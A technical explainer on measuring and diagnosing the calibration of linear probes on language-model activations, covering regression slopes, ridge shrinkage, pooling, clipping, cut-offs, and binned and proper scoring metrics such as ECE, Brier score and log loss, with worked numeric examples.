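A slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 are necessary for calibration but do not prove it. Suppose a probe makes only three different predictions, each equally often:

| Prediction | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 |

The predictions and the success rates both average 0.5. The predictions deviate from this by −0.3, 0 and 0.3, and the average success rates by −0.2, −0.2 and 0.4. The products of the deviations add up to 0.06 + 0 + 0.12 = 0.18, and the squared deviations of the predictions also add up to 0.18. So the slope is exactly 1 and the intercept 0, yet all three predictions are wrong on average. For example, only 30% of the answers with a prediction of 0.5 are correct.

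A straight-line fit can miss this miscalibration because errors in opposite directions cancel. The error formula doesn't separate it out either, because the terms for means and spread are both zero here and the removable miscalibration is counted in the remaining error. Replacing each prediction with the success rate in the table would lower the mean squared error by (0.01 + 0.04 + 0.01)/3 = 0.02, which no shift or rescaling of the predictions can do. Stevens and Poppe treat an intercept near 0 and a slope near 1 as signs of good calibration across the whole range. This is reasonable if the relation between predictions and labels is close to a straight line, and a plot of the average label at different predictions can show whether it is.

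### The dispute over direction

In *How to evaluate models*, Piñeiro, Perelman and colleagues (2008) reviewed how ecologists compare predictions with observations and found no consensus on which to regress on the other. Some researchers thought the direction made no difference, probably because *r*² is the same either way. Piñeiro and colleagues argue that only the regression of observations on predictions is correct, which for a probe means regressing labels on predictions.

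Pauwels, Guyot and Walker (2019), in *Evaluating model results in scatter plots*, argue for the opposite direction, regressing predictions on observations. They first object to an experiment that Piñeiro and colleagues used as evidence. It adds random noise with an SD of 15 to the numbers 1 to 60 to create "observations", then fits a least-squares line to them to get "predictions". The slope of observations on predictions is 1, while the slope of predictions on observations scatters around 0.56. Pauwels and colleagues call this an artefact of the set-up, and they are right that least squares guarantees the slope of 1. But the predictions in this experiment are about as good as the noise allows, so a test that fails them because the slope of predictions on observations isn't 1 is a poor test of prediction.

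Pauwels and colleagues make a better argument with their own example, a deliberately simple simulation of the flow of the river Zwalm in Belgium. The simulation underestimates the peaks and tends to overestimate low flows. Regressing simulated on observed flow shows these errors clearly, but the regression of observed on simulated flow lies close to the line of perfect agreement. They conclude that this second regression makes the model look better than it is.

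Missed peaks are a failure for someone who wants a simulation to reproduce floods, but they are not evidence of miscalibration. Probe A shows the same pattern, predicting 0.57 on average for questions with a success rate of 0.70. In the river example, if the regression line of observed on simulated flow is close to the line of perfect agreement, then for a given simulated flow, the actual flow was about that high on average.

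Part of the confusion comes from the word "calibration". Stevens and Poppe mention a blood-glucose sensor whose "calibration slope" is 8.7 nanoamperes per unit of glucose concentration. This is the slope of the instrument's reading on the true value, the same direction as the slope of predictions on labels. A chemist then uses the line backwards to turn readings into concentrations. This works well with a precise instrument because *r* is almost 1, and at *r* = 1 both regressions give the same line. A probe with *r* = 0.6 is much noisier, so the two lines are far apart.

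### Outcome-calibrated regression

Lee and Chen call the slope of predictions on labels the calibration slope and want it to be 1. They are concerned with research that uses predictions in place of unmeasured outcomes. For example, researchers may predict people's age from brain scans and then examine whether predicted age is related to a disease. If the predictions vary less than the true values, the relation will look weaker than it is.

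They state this exactly in their first proposition. Let θ be the slope of the true outcome on some other variable *W*, and η the slope of predictions on labels. If *W* is related to the predictions only through the true outcome, regressing the predictions on *W* gives ηθ instead of θ, because when two true outcomes differ by 1, their predictions differ by η on average.

Suppose half of the 1,000 questions are algebra problems with an average success rate of 0.60, and the other half are geometry problems with an average of 0.40. The true difference is 0.20. If the topic is related to probe A's predictions only through the success rate, the average predictions for the two topics will differ by 0.36 × 0.20 = 0.072. A researcher without labels would conclude that the model is nearly as good at geometry as at algebra.

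Lee and Chen's remedy, outcome-calibrated regression, minimises squared error while requiring the regression of predictions on labels to have slope 1 and intercept 0 on the training data. They prove that, of all predictions that meet these constraints, the solution is the closest to the least-squares predictions. If the model includes a constant, the method multiplies each least-squares prediction's distance from the mean by 1/R², which leaves the ranking and *r* unchanged.

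The stretching makes individual predictions worse. Lee and Chen simulate data with two or five features and compare least squares with their method on the training data, averaging over 500 repetitions. The slope of the least-squares predictions on the labels ranges from about 0.34 to 0.84, and their method raises it to 1 in every case. With 500 cases, two features and little noise, their method increases the mean squared error from 0.248 to 0.372. With more noise, the error rises from 0.994 to 3.011. The labels in the noisier setting have a variance of 1.5, so always predicting their mean would give about half that error.

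The general formula follows from the split of the error above. If the slope of predictions on labels is 1, SD(predictions) must equal SD(labels)/*r*. With the means equal, the error is then

variance(labels) × (1/*r*² − 1)

This error is larger than the variance of the labels whenever *r*² is below 0.5 (*r* below about 0.71). For probe A, the stretched predictions would have an SD of 0.20/0.6 = 0.33. Their error would be 0.071, compared with 0.0256 before stretching and 0.04 for always predicting the mean. For questions one SD above the average score, the stretched probe would predict 0.83, while their average success rate is 0.62. If the scores are normally distributed, about 13% of the stretched predictions would be below 0 or above 1.

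### Comparing groups with stretched predictions

Lee and Chen accept this loss to get unbiased comparisons. In the algebra and geometry example, the stretching works, since multiplying the difference of 0.072 by 1/0.36 recovers the true 0.20. The stretching also multiplies the uncertainty of the estimate by the same factor, so it gives a better estimate of the size of the difference but no better evidence that a difference exists.

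Their second simulation, meant to show the benefit, uses a true slope θ of 0.5. The least-squares estimates average between 0.002 and 0.013, and none of their 95% confidence intervals contains the true value. The outcome-calibrated estimates average between 0.26 and 0.66, and their intervals contain the true value at least 95% of the time. But their standard deviations range from 0.62 to 3.29, so in the noisiest settings a single study could easily produce an estimate of −3 or +3.

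The least-squares averages are also much lower than the proposition suggests. Slopes between 0.34 and 0.84, as in the first simulation, would give estimates between 0.17 and 0.42. The reported values are instead consistent with features that have no relation to the outcome. With *p* useless features and *n* cases, least squares reaches an R² of about *p*/*n* on its training data by chance. For two features and 200 cases, half of that is 0.005, which is the average that Lee and Chen report. So this simulation mostly shows the effect of stretching noise, and gives little idea of how the method would do with a useful predictor.

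The condition that matters more for probes is that the other variable is related to the predictions only through the true outcome. A probe can break this condition by using the plentiful information about a question's topic in the activations. Suppose probe A had learned that geometry is hard for this model, and were calibrated within each topic. Its average predictions would then be correct, at 0.60 for algebra and 0.40 for geometry, and the correction would stretch the true difference of 0.20 to 0.56. Whether the correction helps or harms therefore depends on what the probe has learned, which a researcher can find out only with some labelled questions from both topics.

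Noise in the labels also lowers the slope of predictions on labels. If a researcher estimates each success rate from five attempts, the variance of the labels in the example rises from 0.04 to about 0.082. Probe A's slope of labels on predictions is still 1, because the noise averages out at each prediction, but its slope of predictions on labels falls from 0.36 to 0.18. Even a probe that predicted every true success rate exactly would have a slope of predictions on labels of only 0.49, and outcome-calibrated regression would stretch its predictions to about twice their proper spread.

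Which regression to use depends on the aim. An operator who uses a prediction to decide which model to send a question to needs the average success rate at that prediction, which comes from regressing labels on predictions. The same applies to medical decisions about single patients, and Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) warn in *Calibration* that poorly calibrated algorithms can harm such decisions. A researcher who has only predictions and wants to know how far two groups differ in their true outcomes needs the slope of predictions on labels to correct for shrinkage. The researcher can divide the estimated difference by that slope without changing the probe, provided that the slope comes from comparable cases with accurate labels and that the group affects the predictions only through the outcome.

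## When is a narrow range of predictions a fault?

Researchers often check a probe by plotting its predictions on the vertical axis against the labels on the horizontal axis. Exact predictions would all lie on the diagonal. The points usually form a flatter cloud, because the predictions are too low for questions with high success rates and too high for questions with low ones. Lee and Chen open their paper with such a plot and treat the flatness as a bias that needs correcting.

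The regression line through this cloud has a slope of 0.36 for probe A, 0.60 for probe B and 0.12 for probe C. All three lines are flatter than the diagonal, but only C's predictions are too close to the mean. A's predictions are calibrated, and B's are too far from the mean, so correcting them would make B's line even flatter. So a line flatter than the diagonal doesn't by itself show that a probe has a fault.

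A calibrated probe's predictions would have an SD of 0.12 here, which is *r* times the SD of the labels. This SD also gives the smallest squared error, so a narrow range is a fault only when the SD is below 0.12. Probe C's predictions have an SD of 0.04, a third of what it should be.

### Limited information

Probe A's range is narrow because its score distinguishes poorly between easy and hard questions. You can recognise this case by a slope near 1 when you regress the labels on the predictions in held-out data. The range should widen only if the ranking improves. If a probe on another layer reached a correlation of 0.8, its calibrated predictions would have an SD of 0.16. At a correlation of 0.1, the SD would be 0.02, and a calibrated probe would predict nearly the same success rate for every question.

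### How a ridge penalty shrinks predictions

Suppose a probe uses a single feature *x*, and we measure both *x* and the label *y* from their averages. Ridge regression picks the weight *w* that minimises

Σ(*y* − *wx*)² + α*w*²

Setting the derivative with respect to *w* to zero gives, for *n* training cases,

*w* = Σ*xy* / (Σ*x*² + α) = covariance / (variance + α/*n*)

Without the penalty, the weight would be covariance / variance. The penalty therefore multiplies the weight, and with it every prediction's distance from the mean, by

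variance / (variance + penalty)

where "penalty" means α/*n*, the penalty per training case. If the penalty is twice the variance, this factor is 1/3. It reduces an SD of 0.12 to 0.04 and so turns probe A into probe C. The correlation stays at 0.6, but the slope of labels on predictions rises from 1 to 3.

How much a given α shrinks the predictions depends on the number of training cases and the variance of the feature. With 1,000 cases and a variance of 1, an α of 2,000 shrinks the predictions to a third. Some researchers add the penalty to the average loss instead of the sum, as in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026). For squared error, an α of 2 would then have the same effect.

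A ridge probe's predictions can also be too extreme. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2027) compared ridge and logistic probes that predict whether a language model will answer correctly. The ridge probes used scikit-learn's default penalty, an α of 1, which is 1/600 per example with 600 training examples. Kale standardised the activations and reduced them to 128 principal components, whose variances are normally far larger than 1/600, so the penalty would have shrunk the predictions very little.

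For factual questions, before the model had answered, the ridge probes had an expected calibration error (the average gap between predicted probability and observed frequency over bins of cases) of 0.220, against 0.156 for the logistic probes. Excess shrinkage is unlikely to explain the difference. Overfitting is more likely, with 128 weights and only 600 examples. But Kale reports neither the slope nor the spread of the predictions, and the calibration error doesn't show whether predictions are too extreme or not extreme enough.

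### Why ridge also changes the ranking

With thousands of features, ridge shrinks some parts of a prediction more than others. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) shows that the one-feature formula holds separately along each principal component of the activations. Ridge therefore removes most of the weight from components with a small variance but leaves most of it on those with a large variance.

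Suppose the penalty is 1 and the probe uses two components, with variances of 4 and 0.25. The penalty leaves 4/5 = 80% of the weight on the larger component and 0.25/1.25 = 20% of the weight on the smaller one. Two questions can then change places:

| | Larger component adds | Smaller component adds | Prediction without penalty | Prediction with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | +0.05 | +0.10 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
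| Question 2 | +0.12 | −0.02 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

Changes like this can improve the ranking. A component that has nothing to do with the label still gets some weight from chance patterns in the training data. Emneby and colleagues show that, without a penalty, the typical size of this weight is

SD(labels) / (SD(component) × √*n*)

It is largest for the components that vary least, which are the ones that ridge shrinks most.

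Emneby and colleagues predicted the birth years of 8,000 people from the language model Llama-2-7B's activations, each made up of 4,096 numbers. They scaled the birth years to have a variance of 1. The mean squared error on the training data was 0.067 without a penalty and 0.251 with a ridge penalty of α = 10,000. Least squares always does at least as well as ridge on the training data. Because there were about half as many weights as people, even activations unrelated to birth year would have removed about half of the training error.

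The unpenalised probe would do much worse on new names. If birth year depends linearly on the activations with evenly distributed noise, textbook formulas for least squares give an error of about 0.28 and a slope of labels on predictions of about 0.86. Some penalty would help by counteracting predictions that are too extreme. An α of 10,000 may not be the best choice for prediction, since Emneby and colleagues chose it to find a direction that the network itself uses.

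A ridge probe's slope of labels on predictions is above 1 on its training data. This is harmless if the slope is close to 1 on new data, but if it is well above 1 there too, the penalty is too strong.

A probe with a narrow range of predictions can still rank well. Emneby and colleagues point out that as the penalty grows, the weights become proportional to each component's covariance with the label. After that, a stronger penalty narrows the range but hardly changes the ranking. A researcher who chooses the penalty by Spearman's ρ or AUROC can therefore end up with predictions that barely vary.

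Barenholtz avoids this by using leave-one-out cross-validation to choose among 29 penalties between 0.01 and 100,000. This method predicts each training case from all the others and compares the squared errors under each penalty. Lugoloobi and colleagues tune the penalty together with the layer and the token position. This makes sense because component variances differ between layers, so the same penalty can be weak at one layer and strong at another.

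*RAPTOR* (2026) describes a logistic probe with a separate penalty for each model, layer and concept. It standardises the activations first, so that a few high-variance features don't dominate the choice of penalty. Some penalty is necessary because a linear probe can often separate the two training classes perfectly. Without a penalty, the weights would then grow without limit, and the predicted probabilities would approach 0 and 1.

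A comparison of ridge with ordinary least squares can also mislead. In *Molecules Meet Language*, Elabid, Brzoza and colleagues (2026) predicted chemical properties from the 256 numbers a neural network uses to represent a molecule. Ridge's R² was 0.034 higher on average, and for one measure of polarity it was 0.867 rather than 0.806. Elabid and colleagues credit the penalty with stabilising the probes. But they had 635,522 training molecules, so overfitting could have lowered the R² of least squares by only about 256/635,522, or 0.0004. Even the largest penalty they list, an α of 1,000, is only 0.0016 per molecule. Some other difference between the two sets of probes probably produced the gain.

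### Early stopping and weight decay

A probe trained by gradient descent usually starts with weights near zero and moves them a little at each step. For a single feature and squared error, the weight after *t* steps is the full least-squares weight multiplied by

1 − (1 − η × variance)^*t*

where η is the learning rate. If η × variance is 0.01, the weight reaches a third of its full value after 40 steps and 95% after 300. Someone who stopped at step 40 would get probe C instead of probe A. With many components, those with a large variance approach their full weights first, so early stopping affects the ranking in much the same way as ridge does.

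Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero at every step. In plain gradient descent this has the same effect as a ridge penalty. Too much shrinkage from either gives a slope above 1 on held-out data but usually changes the correlation little.

### Averaging over tokens

Averaging can make the range of predictions too narrow while improving the ranking. Suppose probe A is trained on single tokens and its predictions are then averaged over four tokens of each question. If the errors at the four tokens are independent, averaging cuts their variance to a quarter. The correlation rises from 0.60 to 0.83, but the SD of the predictions falls from 0.12 to 0.087. At that correlation, the predictions would need an SD of 0.166 for the slope of labels on predictions to be 1, so the slope is 1.9. In real text, the errors at neighbouring tokens are similar, so both effects would be smaller.

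Training the probe on the averaged activations removes this problem, because least squares then sets the scale for the averages. It may not help if only a few tokens carry the information and texts differ in length. The uninformative tokens dilute the score more in long texts, so predictions shrink more for long texts than for short ones. You can check for this by calculating the slope separately for short and long texts.

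Comparing pooling methods is also useful. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) gives separate calibration curves on each dataset for mean, attention and softmax pooling, using probes that estimate how much is at stake in a conversation.

### Clipping and saturation

Clipping changes only the predictions outside its limits. Suppose someone clips probe A's predictions to the range 0.40 to 0.60. If the scores follow a normal distribution, about 20% of the questions get a prediction of exactly 0.60, and their average success rate is 0.67. The overall slope of labels on predictions rises to 1.5, but between the two limits it is still 1.

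To recognise this case, plot the average label at each prediction. The curve follows the diagonal in the middle and bends sharply at both ends. Multiplying all deviations by 1.5 would make the middle too extreme, and it could not separate the questions that now share a prediction of 0.60. A saturated sigmoid bends the curve more gradually. Its outputs may still differ in the fourth decimal place, so a curved map can recover the distinctions unless rounding has removed them.

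### What happens at a fixed cut-off

Suppose an operator gives the cheap model every question with a predicted success rate above 0.70. If the success rates and scores are normally distributed, the four probes pass very different numbers of questions, even though they all rank them in the same order:

| | Share above 0.70 | Average success rate of these questions |
|---|---|---|
| True success rates | 15.9% | 0.81 |
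| Probe A | 4.8% | 0.75 |
| Probe B | 15.9% | 0.68 |
| Probe C | practically none | – |
| Probe D | 33.8% | 0.63 |

Probe C is useless with this cut-off, because a prediction would have to be five SDs above the probe's mean to pass. An operator who knew about the compression could lower the cut-off to 0.567, which would select the same questions as probe A does at 0.70.

Probe A passes only 48 of the 1,000 questions, although 159 have a success rate above 0.70. About 30 of the 48 are among those 159, so A misses roughly 130. The operator's rule still works as intended, because questions with a prediction of 0.70 have an average success rate of 0.70. Probe B passes the right number of questions, but many of them have success rates below the cut-off, and so does the passed group on average.

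The share of predictions above a cut-off is therefore a poor estimate of the share of labels above it. Someone who used probe A to estimate how many questions the model solves more than 70% of the time would get less than a third of the true number.

### Rounding and plots

Rounding loses more information when the range is narrow. If we round to one decimal place, 79% of probe C's predictions become 0.5, compared with 32% of probe A's. Two randomly chosen questions then have the same prediction 64% of the time for C and 23% of the time for A. Rescaling C's predictions afterwards doesn't separate tied predictions, so any rescaling has to come before the rounding.

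The same thing happens when language models grade texts. In *PRISM* (2026), Claude Sonnet scored items from the HANNA dataset. Scores were tied in 55.7% of the compared pairs on a scale from 1 to 10, but in only 19.4% on a scale from 0 to 100. The finer scale may not explain the whole difference, because the descriptions of the scale points and the share of missing scores also changed.

Compression is also easy to miss in a plot. Most plotting software fits each axis to the data, so probe C's predictions, nearly all between 0.38 and 0.62, fill the vertical axis just as probe A's do. The two plots look identical apart from the numbers on that axis. Using the same limits for both axes and drawing the diagonal makes the difference visible.

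### Which corrections help

Probe C is easy to repair if some labelled questions are available that the probe wasn't trained on. The slope of labels on predictions, 3, is also the factor by which C's deviations are too small, so

corrected prediction = mean label + slope × (prediction − mean prediction)

For a prediction of 0.54 this gives 0.50 + 3 × 0.04 = 0.62, the same as probe A's prediction. The correction is only as accurate as the estimate of the slope. The slope's standard error, or typical sampling error, is about 0.2 with 450 labelled questions and about 0.6 with 50. If each label comes from a single attempt, the standard error with 50 questions is about 1.7, which is too large for the estimate to be useful. If the compression comes from a strong penalty on many features, retraining the probe with a weaker penalty may be better than rescaling, because rescaling doesn't change the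 ranking.

Stretching probe A until its predictions vary as much as the labels is a mistake, because the result is probe B, which has a larger squared error. One way of splitting the error makes this mistake tempting. *Breaking the Correlation Plateau* (2026) writes the mean squared error as

(difference of means)² + (difference of SDs)² + 2 × SD(predictions) × SD(labels) × (1 − *r*)

For probe A, matching the SDs reduces the middle term from 0.0064 to zero but raises the last term from 0.0192 to 0.0320, because the last term also contains the SD of the predictions.

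Climate researchers have had the same argument about predicting local weather from large-scale patterns, because the predictions vary less than the real weather does. *Working Group I* of the IPCC, the United Nations panel on climate change, describes two ways to restore the missing variation. "Inflation" multiplies the predictions by a suitable factor, and "randomisation" adds random noise.

In *On the Use of "Inflation" in Statistical Downscaling* (1999), von Storch objects that inflation wrongly assumes large-scale patterns account for all local variation. He also shows that it increases the squared error. If the labels have a variance of 1 and the correlation is *r*, the error rises from 1 − *r*² to 1 − *r*² + (1 − *r*)². For *r* = 0.6 it rises from 0.64 to 0.80, the same 25% increase as from probe A to probe B.

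Von Storch recommends adding noise when a study needs realistic variation. For probe A, the noise would need an SD of 0.16. The individual predictions would become much worse, with a correlation of 0.36 and an error of 0.0512, larger than the 0.04 from always predicting the mean. But about 15.9% of them would be above 0.70, the same share as for the true success rates, and differences between groups would stay the same on average. Inflation would increase these differences by two thirds, even where they were already correct.

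Some weather researchers distrust squared error because it rewards a narrow range. *Investigating How the Fractions Skill Score and Brier Divergence Skill Score Reflect* (2026) warns that forecasters can artificially raise a score of this kind by reducing the SD of their forecasts. Such a score tends to rate uniform rain across a large area above a smaller patch with realistic variation. This objection is good when a forecast should look like real rainfall, but weaker for a probe that predicts one number per question. Reducing B's spread to A's lowers the error because it makes the predictions right on average, and reducing it further raises the error again.

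No rescaling adds information about which questions are easy, so probe A's error can fall only if its ranking improves.

### Telling the causes apart

For a calibrated probe, the ratio SD(predictions)/SD(labels) equals the correlation. A lower ratio means that the predictions are too timid, and a higher one that they are too extreme. The table applies this to the examples above, with all figures from held-out data:

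| Case | Correlation | Slope of labels on predictions | Ratio of SDs | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited information (probe A) | 0.60 | 1.0 | 0.60 | Keep the range and look for a better layer or more training data |
| Strong penalty or early stopping (probe C) | 0.60 | 3.0 | 0.20 | Weaken the penalty, train longer or rescale |
| Probe A averaged over four tokens | 0.83 | 1.9 | 0.43 | Train on the averages or rescale |
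| Probe A clipped at 0.40 and 0.60 | 0.56 | 1.5 overall, 1.0 between the limits | 0.38 | Remove the clipping |
| Predictions stretched to match the labels (probe B) | 0.60 | 0.6 | 1.00 | Undo the stretching |

Noisy labels don't change the diagnosis, as long as the correlation and the ratio of SDs are computed from the same labels. If each success rate is the share of five attempts that were correct, probe A's correlation and ratio both fall from 0.60 to 0.42, so they still match.

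## How is calibration measured when the label is yes or no?

The labels in the examples so far were mostly success rates, but many studies use yes/no labels from a single attempt per question. A prediction of 0.7 can never equal such a label, even if the model answers that question correctly 70% of the time, so you can only judge that prediction together with others.

### From a scatter plot to a reliability diagram

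If you plot yes/no labels against predictions, the points form two horizontal rows, at 0 and 1. Hardly any point lies near the diagonal, so good and bad probes look much the same. The correlation also shrinks, with Probe A's *r* falling from 0.60 with success rates to 0.24 with single attempts, because so much of each outcome is chance.

A reliability diagram plots averages instead. You sort the cases into bins by their prediction, for example 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on. Each bin becomes one point, with its average prediction on the horizontal axis and its share of positive cases on the vertical axis. A calibrated probe's points lie on the diagonal, apart from sampling error. If the curve is flatter than the diagonal, the predictions are too extreme, and if it is steeper, they are compressed. (The axes are the reverse of those in the earlier plots of predictions against labels.)

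The diagram should also show how many cases each point represents, because a point based on a few cases can be far from the diagonal by chance.

For example, a language model might answer 1,000 questions and get 700 right, giving a base rate (the overall share of positive cases) of 0.7. A probe predicts 0.99 for 500 of the questions, and the model answers 450 of those correctly. The probe predicts 0.01 for the other 500, and the model answers 250 of those correctly. The reliability diagram has two points, at (0.99, 0.90) and (0.01, 0.50). The probe has found a real difference between the two groups but exaggerates it, predicting a gap of 0.98 when the actual gap is 0.40.

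We can correct the probe's predictions by replacing 0.99 with 0.90 and 0.01 with 0.50. For comparison, we can ignore the activations and predict 0.70 for every question.

| | AUROC | ECE | Brier score | Log loss | Slope on log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.70 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.611 | undefined |
| Extreme probe (0.99 and 0.01) | 0.738 | 0.290 | 0.294 | 1.389 | 0.24 |
| Corrected probe (0.90 and 0.50) | 0.738 | 0 | 0.170 | 0.509 | 1 |

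AUROC can't distinguish the extreme probe from the corrected one, and ECE can't distinguish the corrected probe from the constant. The Brier score and log loss both rank the corrected probe first, the constant second and the extreme probe last.

### Expected calibration error

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average vertical distance between the points of the reliability diagram and the diagonal, weighted by the number of cases:

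ECE = Σ (*n*_b / *n*) · |*ȳ*_b − *p̄*_b|

where bin *b* has *n*_b of the *n* cases, an average label *ȳ*_b and an average prediction *p̄*_b. For the extreme probe this is 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.49 = 0.29.

*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) distinguishes this binned figure from the quantity it estimates, the average gap between each exact prediction and the true frequency of positives at that prediction. The two are the same in the example because each bin contains only one predicted value. Real probes rarely give exactly the same prediction twice, so their binned ECE is often a poor estimate of that quantity.

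### The Brier score and log loss

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between prediction and outcome:

Brier score = (1/*n*) Σ (*p* − *y*)²

Suppose a question has a true success probability *q* and the probe predicts *p*. The expected score for that question is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The first term is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so predicting the true probability gives the best score on average. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. The second term comes from chance, and no prediction can reduce it. It ranges from 0 to 0.25, whereas an error of 0.1 in the prediction adds only 0.01 to the expected score.

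The chance term makes Brier scores from different datasets hard to compare. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, simulated predictions that equalled the true probabilities. With probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the median score was 0.167. In another simulation, based on a medical prediction problem where most outcomes were more certain, predictions that were 0.1 too high scored 0.064. So a biased model can have a lower Brier score than a perfect model tested on less predictable cases.

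Log loss, also called cross-entropy, uses logarithms instead of squares:

log loss = −(1/*n*) Σ [*y* ln *p* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)]

Log loss is also strictly proper, and training a logistic probe minimises it. It differs from squared error mainly in that it penalises confident errors more heavily. If the probe predicts 0.01 and the answer is correct, the squared error is 0.98 and the log loss is 4.6. A prediction of 0.0001 would raise the squared error only to almost 1, but the log loss to 9.2. A prediction of exactly 0 would make the log loss infinite. Clipping a ridge probe's predictions to the range from 0 to 1 can produce exact zeros, so log loss requires slightly narrower limits.

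In the example, the extreme probe's log loss is more than twice the constant's, while its Brier score is 40% higher. Whether log loss or the Brier score is the better summary depends on how much harm a rare, very confident mistake would do. ECE is the least sensitive of the three to such a mistake because, as *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out, ECE uses only bin averages, so one wildly wrong prediction may barely change it.

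### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score combines calibration with ranking. *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) uses a split from 1973 by Murphy, which separates them:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

If we group the cases by prediction, with *p*_k the prediction in group *k*, *ȳ*_k its share of positives and *ȳ* the base rate, the parts are

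miscalibration = Σ (*n*_k / *n*)(*p*_k − *ȳ*_k)²

resolution = Σ (*n*_k / *n*)(*ȳ*_k − *ȳ*)²

uncertainty = *ȳ*(1 − *ȳ*)

Miscalibration is the average squared distance from the diagonal of the reliability diagram. Resolution measures how far the groups' shares of positives are from the base rate, so it is high if the probe separates likely positives from likely negatives. Uncertainty depends only on the labels. The split into these three terms is exact if all cases in a group have the same prediction. Wider bins leave a remainder because predictions vary within each bin.

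| | Miscalibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| Extreme probe | 0.124 | 0.040 | 0.210 | 0.294 |
| Corrected probe | 0 | 0.040 | 0.210 | 0.170 |

Correcting the probe removes all of its miscalibration and leaves its resolution unchanged. Unlike the earlier split into errors of level, spread and ranking, this split also measures curved miscalibration. For example, the earlier three-value probe would have a miscalibration of 0.02 even though its slope is 1 and its intercept is 0.

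The uncertainty term is also the score of a constant prediction at the base rate. A probe beats that constant only if its resolution is larger than its miscalibration. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) describes the Brier skill score, which compares a model's Brier score with that of a naive system. If the naive system always predicts the base rate, the formula is

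skill = 1 − Brier score / [*ȳ*(1 − *ȳ*)]

This is the error-based R² applied to yes/no labels. It is −0.40 for the extreme probe and 0.19 for the corrected one.

Skill scores for single attempts are often low even for a good probe. On single attempts, always predicting 0.50 gives a Brier score of 0.250, and predicting every success rate exactly would give 0.210. Probe A scores 0.236, B and C both score 0.242, and D scores 0.258. These scores are all close to 0.25, but the differences between them are the same as when the labels are success rates, because chance adds 0.21 to each.

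### The slope on the log-odds scale

For yes/no labels, Cox's original version of the slope of labels on predictions comes from a logistic regression of the outcome on the probe's log-odds:

ln[P(*y* = 1) / P(*y* = 0)] = *a* + *b* · ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)]

For a logistic probe, the log-odds on the right are its raw score. A calibrated probe has *a* = 0 and *b* = 1. As with graded labels, a slope *b* below 1 means the predictions are too extreme (overconfident), and a slope above 1 means they are not extreme enough (underconfident).

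For the extreme probe, predictions of 0.99 and 0.01 have log-odds of 4.60 and −4.60. The observed shares, 0.90 and 0.50, have log-odds of 2.20 and 0. The slope is therefore 2.20 / 9.19 = 0.24. The intercept is 1.10, halfway between 0 and 2.20. The average prediction minus the base rate, here 0.50 − 0.70 = −0.20, is again easier to interpret than the intercept.

A least-squares regression of the same 0/1 labels on the predictions themselves gives a slope of 0.4 / 0.98 = 0.41. Both slopes show that the predictions are too extreme, but they differ, so a study should specify which scale it used.

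The fitted line can also correct the predictions, a method called Platt scaling. If the reliability diagram is curved, one line won't fit, and isotonic regression, which fits any rising step function, can do better if there are enough cases. The slope is undefined for a constant prediction because its log-odds don't vary.

### How bins and sample size change ECE

Errors in opposite directions cancel within a bin. *Calibration through the Lens of Interpretability* (2024) gives an example in which every case in a bin has a true probability of 0.50, but half have a prediction of 0.35 and half have 0.65. Every prediction is wrong by 0.15, but their average is right, so the bin adds nothing to ECE.

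Compressed predictions make this problem worse because they fall into few bins. Nearly all of probe C's predictions are between 0.4 and 0.6. With five bins of equal width, almost all of them are in the middle bin, where predictions that are too low for easy questions cancel predictions that are too high for hard ones. ECE would be 0.003 even with unlimited test data. With ten bins for the same predictions, the boundary at 0.5 separates the two kinds of error, and ECE is 0.064, the true value for C.

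More bins reduce the cancelling but leave fewer cases in each one. The share of positives in a small bin differs from the true frequency by chance, and because ECE uses absolute differences, these chance errors add up. Probe A is perfectly calibrated, so its true ECE is 0. With ten bins of equal size, its measured ECE on single attempts would average about 0.12 with 100 test cases, 0.04 with 1,000 and 0.01 with 10,000. A constant prediction of 0.50 puts all 100 cases in one bin and would have a measured ECE of about 0.04, so on a test set this small it would seem much better calibrated than A.

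*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists this dependence on sample size as a disadvantage of the measure because it makes results from datasets of different sizes hard to compare. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found in simulations that the number of bins that gives the least bias grows with sample size, so no fixed number, such as ten or twenty, is right for every study.

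A simulation can show how much of a measured ECE is noise. It keeps the probe's predictions, draws new yes/no labels with exactly those probabilities, and calculates ECE. Repeating this a thousand times gives the range of ECE values that a calibrated probe would produce with this many cases and these bins. A measured ECE within that range isn't evidence of miscalibration, though it doesn't prove calibration either.

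### Measures with fewer or no bin choices

Equal-count bins solve part of the problem. You sort the cases by prediction and put the same number in each bin, rather than dividing the scale from 0 to 1 into equal widths. Calibration error computed this way is called adaptive calibration error (ACE). *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2026) uses ACE with 20 bins to measure how well language models' confidence in factual statements matches their accuracy.

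For probe C, five equal-count bins give 0.062 instead of 0.003, because the boundaries are now close together where the predictions are. Equal-count bins also avoid nearly empty bins. But the researcher still has to choose the number of bins, and small samples still inflate the result. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) describes a variant called ECEsweep, which increases the number of equal-count bins as long as the share of positives keeps rising from bin to bin. This rule replaces the arbitrary choice, but it assumes that higher predictions go with higher shares of positives.

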